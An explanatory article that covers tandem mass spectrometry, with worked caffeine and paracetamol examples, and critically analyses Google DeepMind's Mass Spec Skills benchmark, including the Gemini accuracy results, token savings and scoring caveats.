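# Google DeepMind's Mass Spec Skills benchmark: 97% with tools, under 4% for Gemini alone

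## How a tandem mass spectrum leads to a molecular structure

*Identifying Molecules with Mass Spec Skills for Antigravity* (Brunck, Ganscha and colleagues, November 2026) announced a set of tools and instructions that Google DeepMind's Gemini models use to interpret tandem mass spectra, the fragment patterns by which chemists identify small molecules. EconoTimes' *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash Matches Frontier Models at 97% Accuracy* (2026) reported that in the company's own test on 100 spectra of known compounds, three Gemini models reached roughly 97% accuracy with those skills and internet access, and stayed under 4% with neither.

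Analytical chemists have long tried to identify the small molecules in extracts of blood, soil or leaf. An extract contains a great many of them, including nutrients, hormones, pollutants, and drugs and the compounds the body turns them into. Tandem mass spectrometry (MS/MS) is the main way to identify them, partly because it detects amounts too small for nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), the other standard technique for working out structures.

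### From sample to spectrum

A mass spectrometer can steer and detect only charged particles (ions), so the sample first passes through a source that gives its molecules a charge, often by attaching a proton (a hydrogen nucleus, written H⁺). The instrument then measures each ion's m/z, its mass divided by its charge. Most small molecules pick up a single charge, so their m/z equals the mass of the ion in daltons, the unit in which a carbon-12 atom weighs exactly 12.

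A tandem mass spectrometer measures m/z twice. A full scan first records the m/z of the intact ions. The instrument then selects one of them, the precursor ion, by letting through only a narrow band of m/z, and drives it into a thin gas, where collisions break some of its bonds. The detector records the m/z of each charged fragment and its intensity, which is roughly how many of that fragment arrive. This list of m/z values and intensities is the tandem mass spectrum. Fragments without a charge never reach the detector, so the chemist has to infer them by subtraction.

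Much can go wrong before anyone interprets that list. If the band is too wide, two different precursors pass through together and their fragments are mixed in one spectrum. If the collisions are too gentle or too violent, the fragments carry little information, and the best energy differs from molecule to molecule. In routine work the instrument also automatically selects the most intense ions, so it can miss faint ones. *Evaluation of MassFrontier, MetFrag, MS-FINDER, and SIRIUS for Metabolite Annotation* (Leonov, Mednova and Chernonosov, 2026) describes this problem in blood serum, where only six of the 28 target compounds yielded a fragment spectrum in automatic mode. The number rose to 26 after Leonov and colleagues gave the instrument a list of target masses, narrowed the band to 0.4 m/z units and concentrated some of the samples.

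### Caffeine, worked through

The masses of hydrogen (1.00783), nitrogen (14.00307) and oxygen (15.99491) are not whole numbers, so the decimals of a molecule's mass help show which atoms it contains. The atoms in caffeine, C₈H₁₀N₄O₂, have a total mass of 194.0804. With the extra proton, the precursor ion should appear at m/z 195.0877.

No instrument hits that value exactly. Chemists express the error in parts per million (ppm):

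$$\text{error in ppm} = \frac{m/z_{\text{measured}} - m/z_{\text{calculated}}}{m/z_{\text{calculated}}} \times 10^6$$

At m/z 195.0877, a tolerance of 5 ppm is 195.0877 × 5 / 1,000,000, or about 0.001, so any ion with an m/z between roughly 195.0867 and 195.0887 counts as a possible caffeine ion.

When the ion breaks, it first loses a neutral piece of mass 57.0215, which fits C₂H₃NO, and leaves a fragment at 138.0662. That fragment then loses carbon monoxide (CO, 27.9949) and leaves another at 110.0713. *Isolation and Identification of Chemical Constituents from Zhideke Granules*, an analysis of a herbal preparation, gives measured values for all three ions:

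| Ion | Formula | Calculated m/z | Measured m/z | Error (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor | C₈H₁₁N₄O₂⁺ | 195.0877 | 195.0867 | about −5 |
| After loss of C₂H₃NO | C₆H₈N₃O⁺ | 138.0662 | 138.0656 | about −4 |
| After further loss of CO | C₅H₈N₃⁺ | 110.0713 | 110.0711 | about −2 |

The precursor alone would not have been enough to identify the molecule. At 195.0867, it is at the very edge of the 5 ppm window around caffeine and closer to the protonated ion of C₇H₁₄O₆, at 195.0863. That is the formula of methyl glucoside, a sugar derivative with nearly the same mass as caffeine but an unrelated structure. The fragments rule out methyl glucoside. The measured precursor and the first fragment differ by 57.0211, within 0.0004 of the mass of C₂H₃NO, and methyl glucoside cannot lose that piece because it contains no nitrogen. The difference is more accurate than either reading because both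 readings are off in the same direction, so most of the error cancels.

We can identify the second loss the same way. Carbon monoxide, molecular nitrogen (N₂) and ethylene (C₂H₄) all weigh 28 to the nearest whole number, but their exact masses are 27.9949, 28.0061 and 28.0313. The measured gap is 27.9945, so the lost piece is carbon monoxide.

Papers sometimes make mistakes even in this simple bookkeeping. The herbal study assigns the first loss to C₂H₄N₂, which weighs 56.0374, about one dalton too little. *Authenticity Assessment of Five Monofloral Honeys Based on Phytochemical Profiles* follows caffeine from m/z 195 to 138 and 110 in citrus honey and gives the same loss as C₂H₂NO, which is one hydrogen short. Both papers still identify the compound as caffeine, and the honey study also checked its result against a commercial standard.

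Even a correct formula does not determine the structure, because different molecules, called isomers, can have the same formula. PubChem, a public database of chemical structures, lists 44,374 isomers for the formula C₁₂H₁₈N₂O₂, according to *JESTR*, a paper on ranking candidate molecules. Isomers have the same exact mass, so measuring the precursor mass more precisely cannot separate them. Only their fragments can distinguish them, and many isomers break into nearly the same pieces.

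### Three routes to an identity

**Library matching** compares the new spectrum with reference spectra, which laboratories have recorded from compounds of known identity. The software usually discards every reference whose precursor m/z falls outside the tolerance, pairs up the peaks that agree in m/z, and computes a score. A common choice is cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

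Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the intensities of the two spectra at the same m/z value, and an intensity is zero where its spectrum has no peak. The score is 0 when the spectra share no peaks and 1 when they have the same peaks in the same proportions. As an example with invented intensities, suppose a new caffeine spectrum has peaks of 50, 100 and 20 at m/z 195, 138 and 110, and the reference has peaks of 40, 100 and 30 at the same values. The numerator is 2,000 + 10,000 + 600 = 12,600, the denominator is about 12,700, and the score is 0.99. Now suppose an isomer has only two peaks, one of 40 at m/z 195 and one of 100 at an m/z where caffeine has no peak. Its score against the new spectrum would be 0.16.

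A high score against a good reference is strong evidence, but a low one is harder to interpret because the same molecule gives different spectra at different collision energies, on different instruments, and with sodium attached in place of a proton. Library makers therefore measure each compound many times. A larger problem is that the method can identify only compounds that someone has already obtained in pure form and measured. Some software helps a little with compounds that are not in the library. For example, the "hybrid" mode in the search program of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can find a close relative, but the chemist still has to work out how it differs from the unknown.

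**Database retrieval** doesn't need a measured reference spectrum. The software searches a chemical database such as PubChem for every structure that matches the precursor's mass, or a formula worked out from that mass. It then ranks these candidates by how well their possible fragments explain the measured peaks. This method can identify a molecule whose spectrum no one has recorded, if the database contains its structure.

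A larger database is more likely to contain the right structure, but it also contains more isomers that can outrank it. Leonov and colleagues compared four programs. With one of them, MetFrag, they searched smaller collections of biological molecules first and then added PubChem to find more candidates, at a tolerance of 10 ppm. At that tolerance, methyl glucoside would have been back among the candidates for caffeine. The four programs proposed structures for most of the serum compounds, but they often ranked chemically implausible ones first, so the team had to go through the lists by hand.

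**De novo identification** proposes a structure from the spectrum without a list of candidates. It is the only one of these routes that can be used for a molecule in no database. Such molecules are not unusual, since many new breakdown products of drugs, and of chemicals released into the environment, have never been measured. It is also the hardest route, because charge moves around inside the ion, atoms rearrange, and several ways of breaking compete, so a chemist can't simply work backwards from the fragments to the structure. *LLMs Depend on Specialist Tools for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in MS/MS Structural Elucidation* (Asher, Stienstra and colleagues, 2026) puts the best published first-guess accuracy on the field's standard benchmark at 23.9%. A failed attempt can still give a chemist the right formula and a few secure fragments to start from.

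Whichever route chemists take, they can't distinguish some molecules by their tandem mass spectra alone. Mirror-image molecules have the same bonds and break into the same pieces, and some other closely related isomers produce nearly identical spectra. To tell these apart, chemists need another kind of measurement, such as NMR, retention time (how long a molecule takes to pass through a separation column), or the speed at which its ion drifts through a gas.

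### How much goes unidentified

Asher and colleagues write that spectral libraries typically hold between 10,000 and 100,000 distinct structures, compared with about 100 million in PubChem. NIST's 2026 tandem library is towards the top of that range, with 3.2 million spectra covering 68,635 compounds, some 17,000 more compounds than in the 2023 release. That is still only about one compound for every 1,500 structures in PubChem. NIST supplies the library only through distributors, so it is not free for anyone to search. Software that relies on the open internet has to use public collections such as MoNA, the MassBank of North America.

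Most measured spectra therefore never get a structure. In *谷歌推出 Mass Spec Skills 质谱识别工具*, a report on Google's release for the Chinese site DoNews, 杨 (2026) writes that libraries can label about 5% of spectra on average and 10% for human samples, but names no source for either figure. According to Leonov and colleagues, researchers can typically identify about 10% of the compounds they detect, even when fragment spectra are available.

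Counting spectra exaggerates the problem somewhat, because one molecule can produce dozens of signals. It may pick up a proton, sodium or potassium, pair with a second molecule, or break apart before the intended fragmentation step. Researchers disagree about how much of the unidentified material consists of such by-products. In 2024 Giera and colleagues looked at about 931,000 known molecules with the collision energy set to zero, and attributed around 70% of the ions they saw to unintended fragmentation. They concluded that many apparently unknown molecules may be fragments of known ones. El Abiead, Mohanty and colleagues (2025), in *A Perspective on Unintentional Fragments and Their Impact on the Dark Metabolome*, reply that pure standards at high concentration don't represent real extracts well, and that most published estimates of the share of such fragments in real extracts are below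 10%. Chi, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic pre-annotation explains the “dark matter” in LC-MS metabolomics*, also found a share below 10% across 61 public datasets.

The reply looks like the stronger case, because the gap remains when researchers group the signals and count molecules instead. El Abiead and colleagues collect several such counts:

- In a carefully cleaned NIST dataset, over 82% of the molecules had no structure.
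- In baker's yeast the figure was 359 of 538, and in the bacterium *E. coli*, about as well studied as any organism, 133 of 255.
- In a widely used human cell line it was 732 of 871.
- In blood, signals that turn up in more than half of all samples have about an even chance of a known identity. For rarer ones the chance often falls well below 5%.

They warn against carrying any one of these percentages over to another kind of sample, and the spread bears them out.

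Many unidentified molecules are already listed in public databases but lack a reference spectrum, as Google DeepMind notes in presenting its tools. Database retrieval can, in principle, identify these molecules where library matching fails. However, a single study produces thousands of spectra, far more than chemists can work through by hand.

### Agents, skills and tokens

This is why there is interest in giving the work to a language model. By itself, a language model takes in text and produces text. Given a list of peaks, it must do the arithmetic, recall candidate structures and compare them in its own output, using only the list and the chemistry it learned in training. An agent is a language model that can also run software tools, such as a library search or a program that calculates exact masses. It runs a tool, reads the result, decides what to do next, and repeats this until it has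 an answer.

A skill is a package that equips an agent for one kind of job. *Gemini for Science*, by Kohli and Matias, introduced a general collection of Science Skills for Antigravity, the Google platform on which Mass Spec Skills also run. According to Google DeepMind's documentation, each skill is a folder containing a main file of written instructions, helper scripts that the agent can run and, optionally, reference documents. Adding a skill gives the model a procedure to follow and programs to use without changing the model itself.

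A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. Developers commonly charge by the token, and a model takes longer to finish when it generates more of them, so the number of tokens per spectrum is a rough measure of the money and time each identification takes. With thousands of spectra in a study, both matter almost as much as accuracy.

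## How Google DeepMind ran the test and what it found

When Brunck and colleagues announced the skills on 25 November 2026, Google DeepMind also reported a test of how much the skills help. The company asked three of its models to identify the molecule that had produced each of 100 tandem mass spectra. The models were Gemini 3.8 Flash, a lightweight model, and Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, which are frontier models (among the most capable available).

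Google DeepMind tested each model under three conditions. In the model-only condition, it had neither internet access nor the skills, and had to name the molecule from the list of peaks. In the internet-only condition, it could go online but had no skills. In the skills condition, it had both internet access and the skills.

### The spectra and the scoring

The spectra come from the Enamine REAL MS/MS collection in the public library MoNA. Enamine is a chemical supplier, and REAL is its catalogue of made-to-order compounds. According to EconoTimes, Google DeepMind confirmed that every structure it chose had a PubChem entry, and left out recordings with too few useful fragments. MoNA lists the identity of each compound, so the team could mark every answer right or wrong. 网易's *97%的识别准确率，DeepMind让AI从质谱碎片中识别未知分子* (2026) notes that all 100 compounds already have public reference spectra, and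 describes the exercise as mainly a test of finding, identifying and checking known molecules.

Google DeepMind allowed three attempts at each spectrum. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can reach different answers from the same peaks, and repeating the task shows how often that happens. If every model had three attempts in every condition, there were 300 attempts for each combination of model and condition, and 2,700 in the whole test. Any attempt that ran for more than an hour counted as a failure. Google DeepMind dropped attempts that failed because of temporary infrastructure faults or quotas, which limit how much a person can use a service in a given time.

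An answer counted as correct only if it matched the recorded structure exactly. A structure with the right formula but one methyl group on the wrong carbon would score zero. If the agent submits one structure per attempt, the share of correct answers is the same as top-1 accuracy, the share of spectra for which the first-ranked structure is correct.

It is less clear how the three attempts combine into one score. EconoTimes gives error rates as shares of attempts, while IT之家's *准确率从 4% 暴涨至 97%！谷歌 DeepMind 给 AI 装上“化学外挂”，解锁质谱分析技能* (2026) gives the same numbers as shares of spectra. For example, if a model gets 69% of its attempts right and the attempts are independent, it scores 69% when attempts are averaged, but 1 − 0.31³, or 97%, when one right answer out of three is enough to pass a spectrum. The calculations below average over attempts, because EconoTimes is more specific and its figures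 most naturally read that way. They also assume that Google DeepMind scored all three conditions the same way.

### The results

| Model | Model-only | Internet-only | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | under 4% | under 25% | about 97% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | under 4% | about 67–75% | about 97% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | under 4% | about 67–75% | about 97% |

The internet-only accuracies in the table are calculated from error rates in press reports. Flash was wrong on more than 75% of attempts, and the two frontier models, Argon and Carbon, were wrong on about 25% to 33%. That range covers both models, and it isn't clear which did better.

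With the peak list alone, all three models scored close to zero, and the published figures don't show a frontier model doing better than the lightweight one. Their scores differed widely with internet access, but were all high and close together with the skills. Flash with the skills beat Argon and Carbon with internet access alone by between 22 and 30 percentage points. According to 网易, models with internet access but no skills tended to make mistakes in searching for spectra and processing the data.

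### Two changes at once

The headline of IT之家 has accuracy soaring from 4% to 97% after Google gave its AI a chemistry plug-in. That comparison runs from the model-only condition straight to the skills condition, and so it includes the effect of internet access as well as the effect of the skills. The internet-only condition lets us separate them:

| Model | Gain from internet access | Further gain from skills |
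|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | under 25 points | over 72 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | about 63–75 points | about 22–30 points |

The headline is roughly fair for Flash, because at least three quarters of its improvement, give or take a percentage point, came with the skills. It is misleading for Argon and Carbon, because between two thirds and three quarters of their improvement came from internet access, before they were given any skills.

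The skills would be more useful to the frontier models in practice than the gain in percentage points suggests, because a chemist who has to act on the identifications cares about how many are wrong. Out of 1,000 spectra like these, Argon or Carbon would misidentify 250 to 330 with internet access alone and about 30 with the skills, an eight- to elevenfold reduction. Flash's errors would fall from over 750 to about 30.

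The split also depends on the order in which internet access and skills were added. Google DeepMind did not test the skills without internet access, so any gain that requires both is credited to the skills. This is probably a large share of the gain, because the skills work partly by querying online libraries and databases, and much of what they do would fail without a connection.

The test's three conditions also don't show which parts of a skill helped. Argon and Carbon may have needed only the written instructions, not the programs. A fourth condition could have tested this by giving them internet access and a sentence in the prompt telling them to search MoNA for a matching spectrum first. If that sentence had raised them from 70% to 90%, most of the remaining gain would have come from knowing the procedure rather than from specialist software. If they had stayed at 70%, the software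 would look much more important.

### Savings in tokens

The models also generated fewer tokens per attempt with the skills than in the internet-only condition. EconoTimes reports that the number fell nearly fourfold for Flash, by half for Argon and by almost a fifth for Carbon.

These figures understate the benefit in one respect, because an attempt that ends in a wrong answer also costs tokens. A laboratory that wants correct identifications should divide the tokens per attempt by the accuracy:

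$$\text{tokens per correct answer} = \frac{\text{tokens per attempt}}{\text{accuracy}}$$

For Argon, the skills halve the numerator and raise the denominator from about 0.67–0.75 to 0.97. Setting the internet-only condition to 100 for each model gives the following:

| Model | Tokens per attempt with skills | Tokens per correct answer with skills |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | just over 25 | about 6 |
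| Gemini 4 Argon | about 50 | about 35–39 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | just over 80 | about 55–62 |

With the skills, Flash therefore needs roughly a fifteenth as many tokens for each molecule it gets right. The most likely explanation is that Flash without the skills uses many of its tokens on improvised searches and scripts that fail, while the skills supply scripts that already work. Carbon apparently wasted fewer tokens than Flash when neither had the skills.

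The savings in money are harder to work out. The published figures cover only the tokens that a model generates. Developers usually also charge for the tokens that an agent reads, including each skill's instructions and everything the tools return, and the skills could well increase that part of the bill. The figures also leave out the specialist programs' computing time. Google's chart shows consumption relative to Argon, according to the caption that 网易 reproduces, and none of the reports gives an absolute number of tokens. We therefore can't convert the savings into dollars per spectrum or compare them with the cost of a chemist's time.

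The sources also disagree slightly about the unit. IT之家 reports the saving per round of interaction, while EconoTimes reports it per attempt. An attempt can contain many rounds, each with a tool call and a reply, so a saving per round would not mean much if the number of rounds went up.

### How far chance could move the figures

A hundred compounds is a small sample. Another hundred from the same collection, chosen by the same rules, would give a somewhat different score. Statisticians usually express this with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook version works badly near 100%: for 97 correct out of 100 it gives 93.7% to 100.3%, and no accuracy can exceed 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this:

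$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured accuracy, $n$ is the number of independent trials, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p$ = 0.97 and $n$ = 100 the result is 0.953 ± 0.037, or about 91.5% to 99%.

One could object that there were 300 attempts for each model, not 100. Putting $n$ = 300 into the formula narrows the interval to 94.4%–98.4%. But this treats three attempts at one spectrum as if they were attempts at three different spectra. They are not independent. An agent that finds the right reference record once will probably find it again, and a spectrum that fits two isomers equally well is likely to cause trouble every time. A standard correction replaces 300 with an effective sample size:

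$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{300}{1 + 2\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between attempts at the same spectrum. If $\rho$ is 0, the attempts are independent and all 300 count. If $\rho$ is 1, the second and third attempts add no information and the effective number is 100. At $\rho$ = 0.5 it is 150, and the interval runs from 92.9% to 98.8%. Google DeepMind would need to release the results attempt by attempt for anyone to calculate $\rho$. Until then 91.5% to 99% is the safer range to quote.

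The main differences are too large to be due to chance. Even if Argon or Carbon got 75 out of 100 right with internet access alone, the top of the Wilson interval would be 82.5%, well below the bottom of the interval for the skills. For Flash, 25 out of 100 gives an interval of 17.5% to 34.3%. With the model alone, three correct answers out of 100 would give an interval of 1% to 8.5%.

The claim that Flash "matches" the frontier models is less well supported. If two models each get 97 out of 100 right on separate sets of compounds, the true difference between them could be almost 5 points in either direction. Here all three models analyzed the same spectra, so knowing which ones each model missed would allow a more precise comparison, but the reports give only "about 97%" for all three. If they all failed on the same three compounds, the cause would probably lie in the spectra or the tools,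 and the choice of model would hardly matter. Failures on different compounds would look more like occasional slips, and running an attempt twice might catch many of them.

### What the rules do to the score

The Wilson interval accounts only for random sampling error. The rules for choosing spectra and counting attempts can also bias the score, some upward and others downward.

Leaving out recordings with few useful fragments raises the score, because a spectrum with only two or three peaks may fit dozens of isomers, and skill in interpreting it can't settle which is right. Choosing compounds with PubChem entries also raises the score, because a database search can then always reach the correct structure. Both rules help the internet-only and skills conditions much more than the model-only condition, where the model scored near zero and had no database to search, so they also widen the headline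 gap.

The one-hour limit can only lower a score. It may have lowered scores most in the internet-only condition, where the models generated more tokens and so probably took longer. If so, part of the benefit credited to the skills comes from speed. But some chemistry programs are slow, and a skill that calls one could also run out of time. The reports don't include the number of attempts that hit the limit in each condition, which would show where it had more effect.

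Dropping infrastructure and quota errors is reasonable for measuring what the models can do when everything works. But a user would experience those errors as failures, so dropping them makes the system look more dependable than it would be in everyday use. Suppose, for illustration, that Google DeepMind dropped 30 of 300 attempts and that 262 of the other 270 were correct. The reported accuracy would be 97%, but a user would have received a correct answer in only 87% of attempts. The rule could also distort the comparison of abilities. Long attempts are more likely to exhaust a quota, and hard spectra tend to produce long attempts, so the dropped attempts may have been harder than average. If Google DeepMind reran the failed attempts, this problem would mostly disappear.

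Exact matching produces lower scores than a measure that gives partial credit. The difference is probably small at 97%, but it could be larger for Gemini alone, which might have worked out the formula and half of the structure for many compounds and still scored nothing on them. The score of under 4% therefore doesn't measure how close the wrong answers were.

Because the score is 97%, the rules that lower it can have taken off at most three points, while the rules that raise it could have added more. The score is therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate how the system would do on a spectrum picked at random from the whole Enamine collection.

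### Missing details

The press coverage omits some facts that matter for interpreting these numbers, including the prompt. IT之家 reports that users of the skills describe the task and the instrument's tolerance in ordinary language, but not what Google DeepMind wrote in the test. It is unclear whether the prompt included the molecular formula. With caffeine, the formula would have ruled out methyl glucoside without any need to look at the fragments. If the models had the formula in the model-only condition and still scored under 4%, their failure is more striking, because part of the work was already done. If they lacked even the precursor's m/z, the test was harder than a chemist's task, because the instrument always records that value.

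It is also unclear which sites the models could visit. IT之家 and 杨, whose reports are nearly identical word for word, describe the internet access in the internet-only condition as restricted, but neither lists what Google DeepMind allowed or blocked. If it blocked MoNA in that condition but let the skills query it, part of the gain in the skills column comes from that access. 网易 reports that models made mistakes in searching for spectra, which suggests that they could reach at least some spectral libraries.

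The reports also don't mention whether Google DeepMind removed the 100 test spectra from the tools' search results. The spectra come from MoNA, which 网易 names as one of the libraries that the skills search. If the spectra weren't removed, an agent could compare one with the record it came from and get a perfect similarity score.

Mirror-image molecules have the same bonds but differ in stereochemistry, the arrangement of their atoms in space. A tandem mass spectrum can't tell them apart, so a scorer has to decide whether naming the wrong one counts as an exact match. Software often decides by comparing InChIKeys, 27-character codes computed from molecular structures. The first block of 14 characters depends on which atoms are bonded to which, and the rest covers stereochemistry, charge and other details. For example, the two mirror-image forms of the amino acid alanine share the first block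 QNAYBMKLOCPYGJ but differ in the second. Comparing whole keys would mark one form wrong when the other is expected, while comparing only first blocks would accept both.

*Mind the Gap*, a 2018 survey of spectral libraries, compared only first blocks, and so ignored charge and stereochemistry. Its merged list of compounds with measured spectra held 261,330 different full keys but only 253,927 different first blocks, or 2.8% fewer. The difference could be larger or smaller among Google DeepMind's 100 compounds. But when a system gets only about three compounds in 100 wrong, even a few that differ from another molecule only in stereochemistry could noticeably change the score.

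Anyone with the Antigravity app can install the skills as a plug-in, but the coverage contains no mention of a release of the test, including the list of 100 compounds, the record of what the agents did and the scoring code. Other researchers could still run a similar test, since the Enamine spectra are public and Google is offering 10,000 scientists six months on its highest usage tier, subject to an eligibility check. However, they would have to write their own prompt and guess how many fragments Google DeepMind considered too few.

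## How Mass Spec Skills work through a spectrum

According to IT之家, an agent using Mass Spec Skills can turn an unlabelled spectrum into a proposed structure and a report that a chemist can audit, all from one prompt. The agent follows the procedure analytical chemists already use by hand. A chemist can also ask for a single stage, such as removing noise, labelling peaks or comparing isomers.

Google worked with analytical chemists and built the skills on open-source tools from their field. IT之家 and 杨 don't name those tools, though the skills search MoNA among other libraries. Both reports mention exact-mass calculations, searches of very large compound databases and simulated bond breaking, which are the usual techniques. The steps below therefore follow the standard method, with well-known programs as examples. Google's own scripts may differ in detail.

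An invented spectrum can illustrate the whole procedure. Paracetamol, the painkiller, and methyl anthranilate, which gives grape flavouring its smell, are isomers with the formula C₈H₉NO₂. With an extra proton, both have a precursor m/z of 152.0706. Suppose the instrument selects that ion and records five peaks:

| m/z | Raw intensity |
|---|---|
| 84.9601 | 200 |
| 110.0600 | 50,000 |
| 120.0444 | 5,000 |
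| 152.0706 | 20,000 |
| 163.1190 | 900 |

### Cleaning the spectrum

The agent starts by reading a file from the instrument, and this step can go wrong. Scripps AI Enablement's *Identify an unknown compound from an MS/MS spectrum* lists common problems: laboratories use many file formats, the same information appears under different field names, and weak noise peaks produce false matches. Matchms, an open-source Python package, can convert the files, standardise the field names and filter the peaks.

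A typical filter deletes every peak below 1% of the tallest, including the one at 84.9601. It also deletes the peak at 163.1190, because a fragment of a singly charged ion can't weigh more than the ion itself. The software then scales the remaining peaks so that the tallest is 100. This puts 110.0600 at 100, 152.0706 (the unbroken precursor) at 40, and 120.0444 at 10.

If the threshold is too low, noise gets through and the later steps treat it as signal. A threshold as high as 15% would delete the peak at 120.0444, the only hint of a second compound. Some researchers use an absolute cut-off instead. *LipidFrag*, a method for identifying fats, ignored peaks below 1,000 arbitrary units and left out spectra with fewer than two informative peaks. An absolute cut-off removes more real fragments from a dilute sample than from a concentrated one.

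### Searching the reference libraries

The agent then runs library matching on the cleaned spectrum and gets a list of known compounds with similarity scores. Any large library contains paracetamol, so with a real spectrum the agent could probably stop here. For this illustration, suppose the library has neither compound.

A mediocre score is harder to interpret than an empty result, because it could come from the right compound or from a close relative. The agent can repeat the search with modified cosine similarity, which also pairs peaks that differ by the mass difference between the two precursors. This finds relatives of the unknown, but an agent that treats such a match as an identification will name the wrong molecule.

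### Inferring the molecular formula

The next step needs the precursor's m/z, the tolerance and an assumption about what gave the ion its charge. If it was a proton, the molecule weighs 152.0706 − 1.0073 = 151.0633. A program lists every combination of atoms with that mass, within the tolerance, and discards the ones that could not form a molecule. One common check counts the rings and double bonds that a formula implies:

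$$\text{RDBE} = c - \frac{h}{2} + \frac{n}{2} + 1$$

Here $c$, $h$ and $n$ are the numbers of carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen atoms, and RDBE stands for ring double bond equivalent. Oxygen doesn't affect the count. For C₈H₉NO₂ the result is 5, which fits both isomers because each has a benzene ring, which counts as four, and a double bond between carbon and oxygen, which counts as one. A clearly negative value means the formula has more hydrogen than its other atoms can bond to.

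At a tolerance of 5 ppm, C₈H₉NO₂ is the only combination of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen that fits. The next closest is C₄H₅N₇, about 18 ppm away. A single match is unusual because the number of possible formulas grows quickly with mass and with the number of elements allowed. If phosphorus is also allowed, C₂H₁₀N₅OP is about 7 ppm away and would fit at a tolerance of 10 ppm.

Programs therefore use more evidence than the mass. SIRIUS, which is widely used, also compares isotope patterns, as *Molecular Formula Identification with SIRIUS* explains. About 1.1% of carbon atoms weigh one unit more than the rest, so a full scan shows a small second peak one unit above the main one. This second peak should be about 9% as tall as the main peak for C₈H₉NO₂ and about 7% for C₄H₅N₇. A chemist who uploads only the tandem spectrum doesn't supply this evidence, because it comes from the full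 scan.

SIRIUS also arranges the fragments in a tree, with the precursor's formula at the root, a formula for each fragment, and a branch for each lost piece. In the example, one branch loses C₂H₂O to give C₆H₈NO⁺ at 110.0600, and the other loses CH₃OH to give C₇H₆NO⁺ at 120.0444. C₄H₅N₇ contains no oxygen, so it can't lose either piece. Böcker and Dührkop (2016), in *Fragmentation trees reloaded*, look for the most probable tree given the measured peaks. Their method needs no database of spectra or structures, so it also works for a formula that nobody has recorded.

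Another program, BUDDY, starts from pairs of a fragment and the piece lost to form it. *Critical review on in silico methods for structural annotation of chemicals* reports that BUDDY's top-ranked formula was correct more often than SIRIUS's on every dataset tested. BUDDY also proposed 193 formulas in blood plasma and 53 in urine that were missing from PubChem. These proposals are the hardest to check because they have no database entry to be compared with.

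The most damaging error at this stage is misidentifying what gave the ion its charge. If the ion had carried sodium instead of a proton, the molecule would weigh 129.0814. After such an error, the program would calculate just as precisely but from the wrong mass, and every later step would search for the wrong molecule.

### Fetching candidate structures

Once the agent has a formula, it can search a chemical database for every structure with that formula. PubChem is the obvious choice, and Google's public collection of science skills already includes a skill for querying it. If several formulas remain, the agent can search for each one or search by the precursor's mass, though the list of structures will be longer.

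The raw list usually contains the same molecule several times, for example in versions that differ only in stereochemistry. Software can merge these by comparing the first block of the InChIKey, as *LipidFrag* did. The merged list for C₈H₉NO₂ would include paracetamol, methyl anthranilate and many other isomers.

A query that is too narrow does more harm here than one that is too wide, because the next step can rank a wrong candidate lower but can't add a structure the search missed. A query can also stop at a fixed number of results, and if the agent doesn't detect this, it will rank an incomplete list as though it were complete.

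### Simulating the fragments and scoring the candidates

To rank the list, a program works out which fragments each candidate could produce and compares them with the measured peaks. MetFrag is the classic open-source example. Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues introduced it in *In silico fragmentation for computer assisted identification of metabolite mass spectra* (2010). In their test, it placed most of the correct compounds among the top three, but the candidates came from KEGG, a collection of biological molecules far smaller than PubChem.

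Programs of this kind cut the bonds in a drawing of the molecule, one at a time and in combination. Paracetamol is a benzene ring with a hydroxyl group (OH) at one end and, at the other, a nitrogen atom that carries an acetyl group (CH₃CO). Cutting the bond between the nitrogen and the acetyl group leaves C₆H₆NO, which weighs 108.0449. The measured ion is 2.0151 heavier because it also contains the proton that gave the molecule its charge and a hydrogen atom that moved from the acetyl group as the bond broke. A program that didn't allow hydrogen atoms to move would miss this ion, which is paracetamol's main fragment.

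Methyl anthranilate has an amino group (NH₂) and a methyl ester (COOCH₃) next to each other on its ring. One cut removes the OCH₃ group, which leaves with an extra hydrogen as methanol. The remaining ion is at 120.0444.

So each isomer explains one peak with a single cut. But a program that cuts bonds mechanically can also get the other peak from each isomer. It can remove both the methyl and the hydroxyl group from paracetamol, which takes two cuts and gives the right mass for 120.0444. It can get 110.0600 from methyl anthranilate in three cuts, by removing the OCH₃ end and then cutting a carbon atom out of the benzene ring. Neither fragmentation is chemically plausible, but if the program only counted the peaks each candidate explains, the two isomers would tie.

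For this reason MetFrag makes unlikely fragments count for less. *Critical Assessment of Small Molecule Identification 2016*, a contest between identification programs, describes its score as one that rises with the mass and intensity of the explained peaks and falls with the energy needed to break the bonds. A simplified score with the same properties is:

$$S = \sum_p \frac{m_p \, I_p}{b_p}$$

The sum runs over the peaks a candidate can explain. For each peak, $m_p$ is its m/z, $I_p$ is its intensity and $b_p$ is the smallest number of bonds the program has to cut. The number of cuts replaces the bond energies MetFrag uses. The sum excludes the precursor peak because every isomer explains it equally well.

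| Candidate | Cuts for 110.0600 (intensity 100) | Cuts for 120.0444 (intensity 10) | Score | Score relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol | 1 | 2 | 11,006 + 600 = 11,606 | 1.00 |
| Methyl anthranilate | 3 | 1 | 3,669 + 1,200 = 4,869 | 0.42 |

Paracetamol ranks first because it explains the tallest peak with a small penalty. If the two intensities were swapped, methyl anthranilate would rank first, scoring 12,371 to paracetamol's 7,103.

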